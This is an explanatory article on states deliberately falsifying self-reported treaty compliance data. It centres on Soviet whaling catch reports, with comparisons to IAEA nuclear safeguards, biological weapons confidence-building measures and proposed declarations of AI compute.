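# Deliberate falsification of self-reported compliance data by states

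## What states report about themselves and how a report can be false

The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986, although its officials had the true figure, 48,721. The corrected total comes from Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), a history of Soviet whaling based partly on formerly secret industry reports.

The whaling convention of 1946, which the Soviet Union had signed, depended on each member to count its own catch. Many international agreements work this way. A declaration is a statement that a state makes, under an agreement, about its own holdings or activities. It is a false report if people in the reporting government know it is untrue or incomplete. Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the reporting state does not control. Agreements on whales, nuclear material and biological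 weapons have all used declarations, with very different amounts of verification. Some researchers now propose using declarations for AI. Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states would declare the large stocks of AI chips on their territory and what those chips are doing.

### Why treaties rely on self-reports

A government can usually find out what its own ships, reactors and laboratories are doing, but outsiders usually can't do so independently without sending people in, which requires the state's consent. States are much more willing to sign treaties that require only declarations. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) recounts that Norway proposed international observers for whaling factory ships in 1955, but resistance, notably from the Soviet Union, delayed the scheme until 1972.

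Inspection also costs money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes stay civil, applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, wrote in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that the agency faced rising demands on a static budget. States' declarations help it decide where to send its inspectors. For example, if it is satisfied that a state has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, it can cut inspections of an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one.

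Secrecy is the other obstacle. States have military and commercial secrets they will not show a rival's inspectors, and treaties allow for this. For instance, a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), ordinary safeguards stop while the material is in that use, and the state must promise not to use it for weapons during that time. Other states then rely largely on the promise.

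Biology poses a further difficulty because nobody is sure what an inspector would count. Nuclear inspectors can add up the kilograms of uranium going in and out of a plant, but germs reproduce, and the equipment for growing them is dual-use, meaning that it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), which Filippa Lentzos wrote for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces this objection back to British statements of 1968. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons and has no inspectors.

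A false declaration can lead to a bad rule when regulators rely on it. Whaling states sent their catch data to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC) used those data to set catch limits. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males, so other IWC members concluded that whalers were taking too many males. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, the IWC then lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to steer whalers towards females, which the hunt had already depleted.

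Among other checks, the IAEA compares the shipments of nuclear material that one state reports with the receipts that another reports, and every quarter it sends governments a list of the ones that don't match. This form of verification takes little effort, since the exporter does not write the importer's report, though two governments could collude. Inspectors then visit, and each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state.

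BWC parties have a third arrangement, the confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are annual data exchanges agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Governments fill in forms for the other parties on matters such as their biodefence work, vaccine plants and any past weapons programmes, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the answers are true.

### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is correct if everything the state declared is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. If a state has four reactors but declares only three, describing each accurately, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

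Inspectors can check correctness comparatively easily because the declaration lists the places to inspect, but to check completeness they have to look for things in places the state never mentioned. For about twenty years the IAEA mostly checked correctness. Rockwood explains that inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites, one facility at a time, and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 showed what this approach could miss. The IAEA's 1995 report to its General Conference records that, from 1992, the agency's governing board reaffirmed in a series of decisions that safeguards had to cover both correctness and completeness.

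Some governments later disputed that the agency had this authority under its standard agreements. Rockwood replies that the drafters in 1970–71 considered and explicitly rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to the material that a state reported. Another objection is that nobody can prove a negative, which the agency concedes. Hans Blix, its director general in the 1990s, acknowledged that no system of safeguards could give absolute assurance that a country had no undeclared activities. Inspectors can still search for signs of such activities, and a thorough search that finds none is some evidence that there are none. Blix compared checking only what a state reports to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

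Even with good access, the IAEA takes a long time to establish that a state's declaration is complete. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. The agency was not accusing those 61 states of hiding material.

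*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem the same way for AI. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute (the computing hardware used for AI) took place as described, and separately that the state had not left out any large cluster of chips or any large use of a declared cluster.

### Four kinds of falsehood

People who want to falsify a declaration have four basic options:

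- Omission: Soviet fleets killed 3,368 southern right whales, a protected species, and Soviet officials reported four.
- Altered detail: when a whale fell slightly short of the legal size, the crew sometimes logged it as half a metre or a metre longer.
- Invented entries: Soviet crews recorded "air whales", animals that nobody had caught, to meet targets for a given area or to account for the amount of product on board.
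- False description of a dual-use site: operators of a declared civil reactor could slip undeclared uranium into it and take out plutonium, while the state went on describing it as a civil reactor.

In practice, people combine omission and alteration. Ivashchenko and colleagues quote an account of minke whaling after 1972 in which crews killed three whales but reported two larger ones, omitting one whale and overstating the size of the other two in a single entry.

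These four kinds of falsification leave different traces. Altered and invented entries are in the document, where an analyst can test them against each other. Overstated whale lengths, for example, could produce a suspicious cluster just above the legal minimum. An omission may leave nothing in the document, so finding it generally takes evidence from elsewhere. A falsely described site can be hard to detect because the building exists, the address is right and a visitor may see just what the declaration led them to expect. The declaration leaves out an activity that may only go on when no visitor is there.

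### Telling a lie from a mistake

An untrue declaration is a false report only if someone in the government knew it was untrue, which can be very hard to tell from outside. In 1962 the Soviet Union told the IWC that its whalers had recovered two numbered scientific tags, one from a sperm whale and one from a fin whale. The Commission's records showed that researchers had fired both tags into humpbacks. According to Clapham and Ivashchenko, in *A Whale of a Deception* (2009), some people assumed that a clerk had miscopied the numbers. This was a reasonable guess because clerks do make such mistakes.

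The IAEA uses the term "discrepancy" for an inconsistency within a facility's records, between those records and the state's report, or between either of them and what inspectors observe. Many discrepancies have innocent causes. If one remains unexplained, the agency may determine that declared material is missing, and a large enough gap in the inventory counts as a possible "anomaly", an observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse. Neither term means that the state lied. The agency records late filing separately, in a statement of reporting delays that it sends each government twice a year. A late declaration may still be true, and a government that files nothing has broken its commitment without making a false report. Failure to file is common in the biological regime, where fewer than half of the parties have usually submitted their CBMs.

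If a private company deceives its own government, and the government passes the figures on in good faith, the declaration is untrue but the state has not lied. Japanese coastal whaling stations misreported their catches of sperm and Bryde's whales until at least 1987. Ivashchenko and colleagues found no evidence that this was part of a planned deception authorised at the highest levels of government, as the Soviet one was. The Soviet Union could hardly have blamed private fraud, since the state owned the whaling fleets. The distinction is less clear when a government prefers not to look closely at its companies' figures, because it can then stay ignorant for a long time.

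One of the three kinds of evidence that can settle the question of intent is double bookkeeping. Soviet factory ships kept a secret log of the true catch alongside the record meant for the IWC, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for that. An investigator still has to work out which record is accurate. For the fleet *Vladivostok* in 1968, the scientists' and inspectors' reports both listed 133 bowhead whales, a protected species. The production report for the same season listed no bowheads and a suspiciously larger number of fin and sei whales, although it too was secret and not meant for foreigners.

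Internal orders are a second kind of evidence. The biologist Yuri Mikhalev recalled that on his first voyage, in 1964, a senior colleague logged a Bryde's whale as a sei whale because the KGB officer on board had told him to. Bryde's whales don't live in the Antarctic, so an accurate entry would have revealed that the fleet was hunting where it shouldn't. Other orders prove less. When inspectors on another fleet reported finding only undersized sperm whales in their area, Moscow telegraphed back that they must take all measures to meet the production target. The telegram is good evidence that the ministry knew about illegal killing, but showing that it also lied requires evidence of the later step, in which officials struck the illegal whales from the record before it went abroad.

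States sometimes confess to earlier false reports. In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, told a scientific conference about the illegal Soviet whaling. In Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), the editors describe this as practically "a national confession". Russia's CBM submission of 1992 acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme. In both cases the government that confessed had succeeded the one that lied, which made the admission much easier. A confession may also be false or incomplete, like any other declaration. When Iraq made new admissions about its weapons in 1995, inspectors used documents obtained at a farm near Baghdad to verify parts of them and to find further leads, according to a report to the United Nations (1995).

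### Confidential does not mean unchecked

Whether a declaration is public does not determine whether anyone tests it, although people often confuse the two questions. Declarations can be public or confidential, and some of each kind are tested while others are not.

| | Someone checks it | Nobody checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Nuclear declarations to the IAEA | CBMs that a state shares only with other BWC parties |
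| Public | The 2016 assessment of a German military laboratory | CBMs that a state also publishes |

The IAEA protects the confidential information that states give it, but its inspectors still check that information, so a declaration can be seriously tested without being public. By contrast, 30 BWC parties had made their CBMs public by the treaty's 2016 review conference. Journalists and researchers can read these forms and notice oddities, but without independent evidence they can only judge whether a form looks plausible, and a state that lies competently will submit one that does.

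In 2016 the German Ministry of Defence opened its microbiology institute in Munich to 20 international experts, who published their assessment that the work there was within the permitted purposes. UNIDIR points out that voluntary exercises like this are limited as tools of verification. Germany chose the site, and the visit tested whether what it said about one building was correct but could not test whether it had declared everything.

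Whether a promise of confidentiality makes governments more candid in the first place is a separate argument.

### How much a clean report is worth

If a state files a declaration with nothing incriminating in it, other states can use Bayesian updating to work out how much this should reassure them. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Say there is a 20% chance, before any report arrives, that the state is violating the agreement. Compliant states file a clean report 98% of the time (the rest make clerical errors or have something odd to explain). Violators file one 95% of the time, since almost all of them lie. The chance that a state with a clean report is a violator is then

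(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.190 / 0.974 = 19.5%.

The report has moved the estimate by only half a percentage point, because honest states file clean reports hardly more often than dishonest ones do.

Now add checks that expose half of the violators' false clean reports and never accuse an innocent state. If a clean report comes through unexposed, the sum becomes

(0.20 × 0.475) / (0.20 × 0.475 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.095 / 0.879 = 10.8%.

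The paperwork is the same as before, and nearly all of the extra reassurance comes from checks that could have exposed a false report and didn't. To bring the chance that a clean report is false down to 5%, the checks would have to expose about 78% of the false clean reports.

These calculations assume that the checks cover the places where violators hide things. Suppose instead that four out of five lying violators keep the forbidden activity at an undeclared site, and that inspectors visit only declared sites, where they still catch half of the violations. Inspectors then expose one false report in ten. If a state reports no violation and inspectors don't expose the report as false, the chance that the state is in violation is still 17.9%.

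## Soviet whaling and its false catch reports, 1948–1972

Until 1972 the IWC had no observers on whaling ships, so no outsider compared a country's catch reports with the whales on its decks. Fifteen countries signed the whaling convention in December 1946, it took effect in November 1948, and Soviet crews began whaling illegally in the Antarctic season of 1948–49. Their only factory ship there at the time was the *Slava*, which butchered whales at sea after smaller boats called catchers had killed them and towed them in. Norwegians had been on board for the ship's first two seasons, which Ivashchenko and colleagues give as the reason the illegal catches didn't start sooner.

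### What whalers had to obey and report

The Commission's rules changed over the years, but most were of four kinds:

- Catch limits: in the Antarctic the Commission set one limit for all countries and species together, counted in "blue whale units". One blue whale used up a unit, as did two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The limit was about 15,000 units in the mid-1950s and 4,500 by 1965–66.
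- Protected species: right, bowhead and gray whales were off limits to commercial whalers from the start. The Commission fully protected humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963, and both humpbacks and blue whales in the North Pacific in 1966.
- Minimum lengths: in the North Pacific in 1948, these were 70 feet for a blue whale, 60 for a fin, 40 for a sei and 38 for a sperm whale.
- Closed seasons and areas, and a ban on killing calves or females with milk.

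Whalers had to send the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. Each factory ship also had to carry an inspector appointed by its own government.

Governments had legal ways around these rules. A member that objected to a decision within 90 days was not bound by it, and any member could issue permits to kill whales for research. The Soviet Union did both, objecting to cuts in the catch limit and to protection for blue whales, and issuing permits for research catches that led to no publications. But objections were public, so rival whalers would have learned from them what the Soviet fleets were about to hunt.

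Outsiders clearly had the national catch figures, though Ivashchenko and Clapham don't say whether the Bureau published catches by country. In 1982, eleven years before the Russian government admitted the deception, the whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen printed the official Soviet share of the 1961–62 Antarctic catch, 18.5% (the true share was 28%). Not knowing that the reported catches were false, they also used them to calculate that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it would have. Scientists advising the Commission in the early 1960s also had Soviet figures for whale lengths and hunting effort. Soviet officials therefore falsified their reports even though they could expect rivals and scientists to study them.

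### How officials cleaned the record

Crews first recorded each whale accurately. The catcher's crew wrote the species, position and time of the kill on the front of a form called a whale passport. Scientists on the factory ship filled in the back with the whale's sex and length and, for a female, any milk or fetus. A seaman on the processing deck kept a journal with similar but less detailed information.

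Daily or weekly, the national inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" these data for the official record. They deleted protected species or replaced them with fin, sei or minke whales, which were usually legal. They also deleted calves, females with milk, most undersized whales, and any otherwise legal whales killed in a closed area or season. The convention required an inspector on board to enforce its rules, but on Soviet ships he was one of the two people mainly responsible for falsifying the data.

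At the end of the season they edited the records again, sometimes with the help of the fleet's scientists. They left in a few infractions to make the record look realistic. On the voyage home, officers told the crew what to say if anyone asked how many whales they had caught. The data then went to the Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow, which combined the fleets' figures and sent the result to the Bureau. One former inspector remembered fleets sometimes writing to the Bureau directly, but other witnesses disagreed. Ivashchenko and colleagues think the other witnesses are probably right, because someone had to keep the fleets' combined false totals within the Soviet quota.

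Substituting one whale for another in the reports caused bookkeeping problems because planners calculated the weight of a catch from a table of lengths. A crew that overstated the length of an undersized whale also added weight that didn't exist, so crews sometimes compensated by recording larger whales as shorter than they were. In 1967 the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* complained that the fleet was reporting undersized fin whales as legal sei whales, blue whales as fin whales, and single right whales as pairs of humpbacks.

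That fleet's production report for 1967 lists 4,785 whales of four species. Its scientists and inspectors counted 5,097, including 132 right whales, 124 gray whales and 43 blue whales, none of which appear in the production report. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013), point out that even the reported catch was partly illegal, because it included 267 humpbacks, which the Commission had protected in that ocean the year before. The scientists had counted 36 humpbacks.

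For the Soviet land stations in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, Ivashchenko, Brownell and Clapham (2014), in *Distribution of Soviet catches of sperm whales*, found that surviving internal records match the numbers of sperm whales that the Soviet Union reported. However, staff regularly recorded slightly undersized whales as longer than they were. Almost every species within the stations' reach was legal to catch, and the minimum length for a sperm whale was lower than for ships at sea. Officials seem to have falsified data mainly when accurate figures would have revealed a violation.

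### True and reported catches

The table compares the Soviet Union's reported catches with the true catches given by Ivashchenko and Clapham, who drew on the IWC's corrected database and formerly secret Soviet reports. The Antarctic figures cover 1946–86 and the North Pacific figures cover 1948–79.

| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, true | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, true |
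|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 686 | 689 |
| Bryde's | 19 | 1,468 | 3,517 | 3,466 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Gray | – | – | 1 | 149 |
| Bowhead | – | – | 0 | 145 |
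| Other | 1,539 | 1,405 | 549 | 547 |
| **Total** | **185,768** | **338,336** | **169,615** | **194,177** |

Actual Soviet catches exceeded reported catches by 177,130 whales, with 152,568 of these in the Antarctic and 24,562 in the North Pacific. This difference understates the deception because invented whales offset some of the missing ones. When each species is counted separately in each ocean, the reports omitted about 190,000 whales that crews had killed and included about 13,000 that they hadn't. Sperm whales recorded with a false sex and length still count as reported in these figures.

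The reports omitted a net 45% of the Antarctic catch and 13% of the North Pacific catch. Intensive whaling in the North Pacific lasted for a shorter time and involved fewer fleets. In the Antarctic, the reports could omit thousands of whales in a single season. In 1966–67, for example, the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet killed 5,127 whales, but the Soviet government reported 2,727. Clapham and Ivashchenko add that two other fleets left out 5,323 whales that season.

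Published world totals for unreported whales differ slightly, and Ivashchenko and Clapham give two in the same paper: 177,130 in the text and 178,726 in the abstract. Sperm whales account for almost all of the difference. The researchers lacked true catch records for some fleets and seasons, so they added an estimate based on how far officials had understated the catch in seasons with both true and official records. In 2013 this gave a North Pacific total of 195,783 whales of all species. They later found the missing data for one fleet's 1969 season, which reduced the total by 1,606 to 194,177. The figure in the abstract fits the old total, and the figure in the text fits the new one. The remaining difference comes from a ten-whale discrepancy in the reported Antarctic catch, given as both 185,778 and 185,768.

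In 2009, the year before Ivashchenko found the North Pacific fleets' reports in archives in Vladivostok, she and Clapham gave a higher figure for the unreported catch, probably well over 200,000. Figures for single species are still changing. A later count of North Pacific right whales came to 762, according to a text from the American fisheries agency NOAA that ODU Magazine republished. These revisions are small compared with the total, and "about 180,000" remains a fair summary.

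### Why officials invented fin and sei whales

The Soviet government hid some of its whale catches and exaggerated others. Officials reported about 9,200 more fin whales than their fleets killed and, in the North Pacific, 3,665 more sei whales.

The simplest explanation is that officials reported these whales to account for oil and meat from illegally killed right whales. The pattern in the North Pacific fits this well. In 1967, Soviet crews there killed at least 134 right whales and 124 gray whales, and officials reported 1,994 sei whales although the fleets had killed at most about 990. In the Antarctic, however, the reports understated the sei whale catch by more than 26,000. Perhaps officials had less room to report extra sei whales there because each one counted against the Soviet share of the catch limit.

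The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested that Soviet fleets exaggerated their catches during the Antarctic season to end it early. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics closed the season when reported catches reached the limit. The other countries' ships would then go home, leaving the Soviet crews to hunt without competitors or witnesses. Ivashchenko and Clapham looked briefly at the catch data and doubt that the over-reporting was large enough to shorten a season.

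A rough calculation supports their doubt. The invented Antarctic fin whales come to about 4,000 blue whale units over the whole period, but the blue, humpback and sei whales that officials left out come to about 32,000. On balance, the false reports would have made the limit appear to fill more slowly. Officials could still have inflated the total in a particular season, since the calculation covers four decades and includes whales killed outside the regulated hunt.

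Soviet officials also underreported some catches of species that were legal to hunt, for reasons that are unclear. Hunting humpbacks in the North Pacific was legal until 1966, yet in 1964 officials reported only 242 of the 1,409 that Soviet crews killed there. Ivashchenko and colleagues suggest that the officials feared criticism from other IWC members if the catch appeared to rise too sharply.

### Targets and bonuses

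The State Planning Committee set production targets for every Soviet industry, and whalers had five-year, annual and monthly targets. A crew that met its target earned a bonus of 25% of salary, and one that beat it by 20% earned 60%. Whaling already paid unusually well, so many people competed for the jobs. Captains who fell short could lose their rank, and workers with poor ratings could lose their place on the next voyage.

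Planners often raised a fleet's target to match its last result, so a successful year made the next one harder. For 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* had a target of 128,500 tons and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000. Planners then doubled its target for the North Pacific. Whale populations couldn't sustain the rising catches, and the fleets' own scientists said so in secret reports that the ministry ignored.

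The planners also judged whalers by the wrong measure, the calculated weight of the whales they killed. They did so because they grouped whaling with fishing, where the weight of the catch is close to the weight of the product. A rotten whale therefore counted as much as a fresh one, and crews sometimes hauled a carcass on deck, measured it and threw it back without taking even the blubber.

In the reports they examined, mostly from the North Pacific, Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one fleet that beat its annual target by as much as 20%. The *Dalniy Vostok* reached 121% in 1967. That September, the fleet had fallen short of its August target and was under pressure to catch more baleen whales (the group that includes right, blue and fin whales) for the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. It entered the Okhotsk Sea, found 126 right whales gathered off Sakhalin Island and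 killed them all in about a week. The inspectors wrote that the fleet would have missed its annual target had it followed the regulations strictly. They issued a warning or fine for one of the 132 right whales the fleet killed that season.

Inspectors had little reason to be strict, because they worked for the same ministry as the captains and received the same production bonuses as the crew. But they described the conflict frankly in their secret reports. In 1966 the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* recorded that the fleet had killed 4,391 of its 6,006 whales (73%) in violation of the rules and had still missed its target. They explained that they had allowed all these violations for the sake of the plan, since legal whales alone would not have been enough.

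In 1968 the inspectors on the same fleet imposed strict penalties at the start of the season. Illegal whales still made up 44.5% of output, and the fleet reached only 57.9% of its monthly target. Later, two telegrams arrived from Moscow at the same time. In one, the first deputy minister of fisheries called the continued killing of undersized whales unacceptable. The other was a suggestion that the fleet produce 12,000 tons more than planned. After the inspectors threatened them, the captains tried to avoid lactating females and caught nothing for three days. By autumn the fleet was hunting in the main breeding area for sperm whales, and the inspectors wrote that no reprimand or fine could slow the killing there.

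Nobody on board could resolve this, because their superiors set the targets. When Mikhalev and some fellow biologists protested to the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, he offered to stop the illegal whaling the next day if they could tell him how to replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren. According to Clapham and Ivashchenko, Ishkov answered: "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!" This account relies on Mikhalev's memory, but it is consistent with what the inspectors wrote at the time.

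The targets led directly to the illegal killing and indirectly to the false reports. According to figures from a whaling conference in Moscow in the early 1960s, 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch was illegal. Officials who reported those whales honestly would have had to stop killing them or defend the practice at the IWC, and either could have endangered the plan.

### How false data on sperm whales changed a rule

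Male sperm whales grow much longer than females, so the minimum length of 38 feet (11.6 metres) protected most females, even though it applied to both sexes.

As baleen whales became scarce, the Soviet fleets in the North Pacific turned to sperm whales, and their annual catch rose from about 3,000 in 1962 to 15,205 in 1966. Many of these whales came from groups of females and young that were up to 95% female. Scientists with the fleets reported that undersized whales made up 72% of the *Dalniy Vostok*'s catch in 1967 and 86% of the *Vladivostok*'s.

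Soviet officials couldn't report the true catch, so they left out many of the whales and gave others a false length and sex. They probably had to change both, because changing only the length would have filled the record with improbably long females. In 1970 and 1971, Soviet crews killed 9,011 females and 5,725 males (61% female), but the Soviet Union reported 1,789 females and 12,290 males (13% female).

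These figures misled the Commission into lowering the minimum length to 9.2 metres in 1972. A table in the 2013 revision by Ivashchenko and colleagues gives the earlier minimum as 35 feet, which had been the limit for land stations. By then Soviet fleets had been killing more females than males for years. Surviving records give the sex of 55,383 sperm whales from the peak years of illegal whaling, 1964–71, and 31,921 of them were female.

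The mistake was worse because international observers joined the ships in the same year. After that, the secret and official Soviet figures for North Pacific sperm whales agree almost completely. If the old minimum length had remained, the observers might have made it effective for the first time, but crews could now legally kill many of the females whose catches they had previously had to hide.

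It's hard to say how many more females died because of the new rule rather than the earlier illegal hunting. Ivashchenko and colleagues think the loss of so many breeding females probably still slows the population's recovery.

In 1964 the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission reported that far too many whales, especially sperm whales, had recorded lengths at or just above the minimum. Soon afterwards the Commission acknowledged "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the 38-foot minimum for sperm whales on a large scale. Its members knew that some of the lengths were false, but they still relied on the sexes recorded in the same reports.

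### Who suspected

Other whalers began to suspect the Soviet fleets in the early 1950s, when they saw them killing whales out of season. H. K. Salvesen, a prominent British whaler, tried to organise a boycott of an IWC meeting in Moscow. Soviet under-reporting was still small compared with later years, and Ivashchenko and Clapham suspect that some of this early talk reflected a general distrust of the Soviet Union.

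The expansion of the Soviet fleet should have raised more questions. From 1959–60 to 1961–62 the Soviet Union agreed to limit its Antarctic catch to 3,000 blue whale units, a fifth of the total. Two fleets could easily have taken that, yet the number of Soviet fleets there rose from two to four. In 1962–63 Soviet crews took almost 34% of the Antarctic catch, although their agreed share was 20%. Other governments may have assumed that the Soviet Union, with its planned economy, was willing to run the extra ships at a loss.

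Humpbacks provided better evidence. In the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, the *Slava* and the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* killed almost 25,000 of them south of Australia and New Zealand. The populations collapsed, and whaling stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales. In 1963 the IWC "took note" of a very sharp rise in humpback deaths in the region.

Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist who had studied these humpbacks for years, estimated in a 1965 paper how fast they were dying and found that the reported catches were far too small to account for the deaths. After considering other possibilities, he concluded that someone was killing large numbers of humpbacks illegally. He didn't name a country, but he cited as evidence the two humpback tags that the Soviet Union had attributed to other species. The thousands of missing humpbacks made a clerical error a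 much less convincing explanation for those tags. Nobody at the IWC followed up his argument.

Another clue came from the Committee of Three, a group of independent scientists whom the IWC had asked to assess the Antarctic whale populations. They looked at catch per unit of effort, the number of whales caught for a given amount of hunting. This number should fall as a population shrinks, because crews have to work harder for each whale. The average length of the whales should also fall as hunters remove the older ones. Both were falling in every other country's data, but committee member Sidney Holt later described the Soviet figures as "all over the place".

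False catch reports could easily have produced this result, since the number of whales recorded no longer depended on how hard the crews had worked. The committee set most of the Soviet data aside and based its analysis on the rest. This was sensible, since its job was to estimate whale numbers, and its work led the IWC to cut the catch limit sharply. But the committee did not investigate why the Soviet data made no sense. Holt recalled that Alexei Solyanik, the most successful Soviet fleet commander, had advised him that the committee "should not waste too much time" on those data.

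There was at least one direct sighting, in June 1967, when people on an aircraft over the Bering Sea photographed a Soviet catcher with its harpoon line out and a few gray whales nearby. The crew of a United States Air Force plane later identified a Soviet factory ship in the area with carcasses on deck. The Soviet Union reported catching only one gray whale from 1948 to 1979, but its true catch for 1967 alone included 124 in the Bering Sea.

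Hindsight may have influenced some of this evidence. Holt described his suspicions to Ivashchenko and Clapham between 2010 and 2013, long after the truth became public. This problem does not affect Chittleborough's paper or the record of a series of meetings in Norway in 1960, which Tønnessen and Johnsen published while the Soviet catches were still secret.

Norway had left the convention the year before, and its whaling companies and officials were discussing on what terms it might return. Some of those present noted that Soviet delegates voted against every proposal to lengthen the hunting season or suspend the catch limit, which was strange for a country with a growing fleet. They concluded that the Soviet Union did not obey the convention and valued it only for "imposing restrictions on their competitors". Soviet delegates had sounded like conservationists in the 1950s. In 1956, for example,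 they praised a lower catch limit as a progressive step and criticised the seven countries that objected to it, while their own fleet was already filing false reports.

Few people seem to have guessed how large the deception was. Whalers who saw a Soviet ship hunting out of season could tell it was breaking a rule, but they couldn't tell from this that the official totals left out thousands of whales. When other countries asked why the Soviet fleets reached the Antarctic early and left late, Soviet officials said the fleets had stopped in the tropics to train harpooners.

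### Why nobody accused Moscow

The Norwegians never repeated their charges at the IWC because they feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw from its agreements, leaving no deal at all. This fear was reasonable at the time, since Norway, Japan and the Netherlands all left the convention for part of this period in a dispute over national shares of the catch. Without them, the members couldn't agree on a common limit, so whaling countries set their own, and in 1959–60 the total catch exceeded the previous limit by about 1,000 units. Governments that wanted any limit at all needed the Soviet Union to stay. But the agreement had little effect on Soviet whaling, since the ministry set its production targets without regard to the catch limit.

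Members could more openly accuse an offender outside the Commission. In the mid-1950s the Japanese delegation presented documents proving that the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory ship owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, had hunted in closed seasons and areas. The ship sailed under the Panamanian flag for a company outside the IWC, so the accusation didn't endanger the agreement among the other whaling countries.

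The Commission also had no procedure for one member to report another's violations. Its record of infractions contained only what each state reported against itself. Holt remembered that people often talked, in committees and in the corridors, about Soviet ships whaling where and when they shouldn't have been. Little of this reached the final reports, although some survives in the unpublished papers of the Commission's technical and infractions committees.

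Self-reporting could even make the Soviet Union look more compliant than it was. According to the IWC chairman's report for 1958, Soviet crews took fewer undersized whales in the 1957–58 season than in the one before because the larger number of catchers let gunners choose their targets more carefully. But in February and March of that season, the *Slava*'s crews killed 1,500 humpbacks in less than a month, taking animals of every size, including calves.

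Whaling countries strongly resisted proposals to let the Commission record what others had observed. Some had their own reasons to prefer the existing system. Norwegian whalers suspected the Japanese of also breaking the length rules, and crews of many nations reported slightly undersized whales as meeting the minimum length.

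## Whaling observers, the exposure of the Soviet catches and the Japanese data, 1954 to the present

In 1954, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, Norway proposed putting a foreign observer on each factory ship, which would have given the Commission an account of the catch from someone other than the whaling country. An earlier history they wrote with Brownell dates the proposal to 1955. Procedural rules kept it off the official agenda until 1957, and the scheme didn't start until 1972.

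### The Soviet conditions

By 1961 people in the Soviet whaling industry had a good idea of how much observers would reduce their catch. Scientists with the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet warned in a secret report that international control was a real possibility "in the very near future". They wrote that if observers came, the fleets would lose the 60% of their Antarctic catch that broke the rules, and they expected humpbacks to disappear from the catch. Humpbacks made up 2,176 of the fleet's 5,046 whales in the 1961–62 season.

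Soviet delegates could hardly give this as their reason for opposing observers. They set a series of conditions instead:

- Between 1959 and 1961, when Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention, the Soviet Union declined to attend meetings about observers. It called the scheme "valueless" unless it bound every country whaling in the Antarctic.
- Before the countries had agreed on their shares of the catch, Ishkov, who was then the Soviet commissioner as well as the fisheries minister, said that observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries. None of the other four countries whaling in the Antarctic was communist.
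- After the five countries settled the shares in June 1962, the Soviet Union said that no useful discussion could take place until all five had ratified that agreement, which took another year.
- In 1964 it said that it couldn't go ahead with observers until the others revised the shares to its satisfaction.
- In 1965 it said that it favoured the scheme, but that both the observers and the catch limit should also cover land stations that caught Antarctic whales. It still wanted new shares.

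In October 1963, the five governments signed the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships* (1963). On paper, the scheme was fairly strong. The Commission would appoint the observers, pay each of them £750 a season, and be the only body that could give them instructions. Each government could place one of its nationals on every foreign expedition, so a Soviet factory ship might have carried Norwegian, British, Dutch and Japanese observers at the same time. The observers could examine all the catch records and check the species, size, sex and number of whales. They could report a serious infraction to the Commission at once, but had no power to stop it.

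But the agreement would take effect only when all five governments had accepted it, so any of them could block it by doing nothing. It would also lapse with the 1962 agreement on shares, and it expired after the 1965–66 season without coming into operation.

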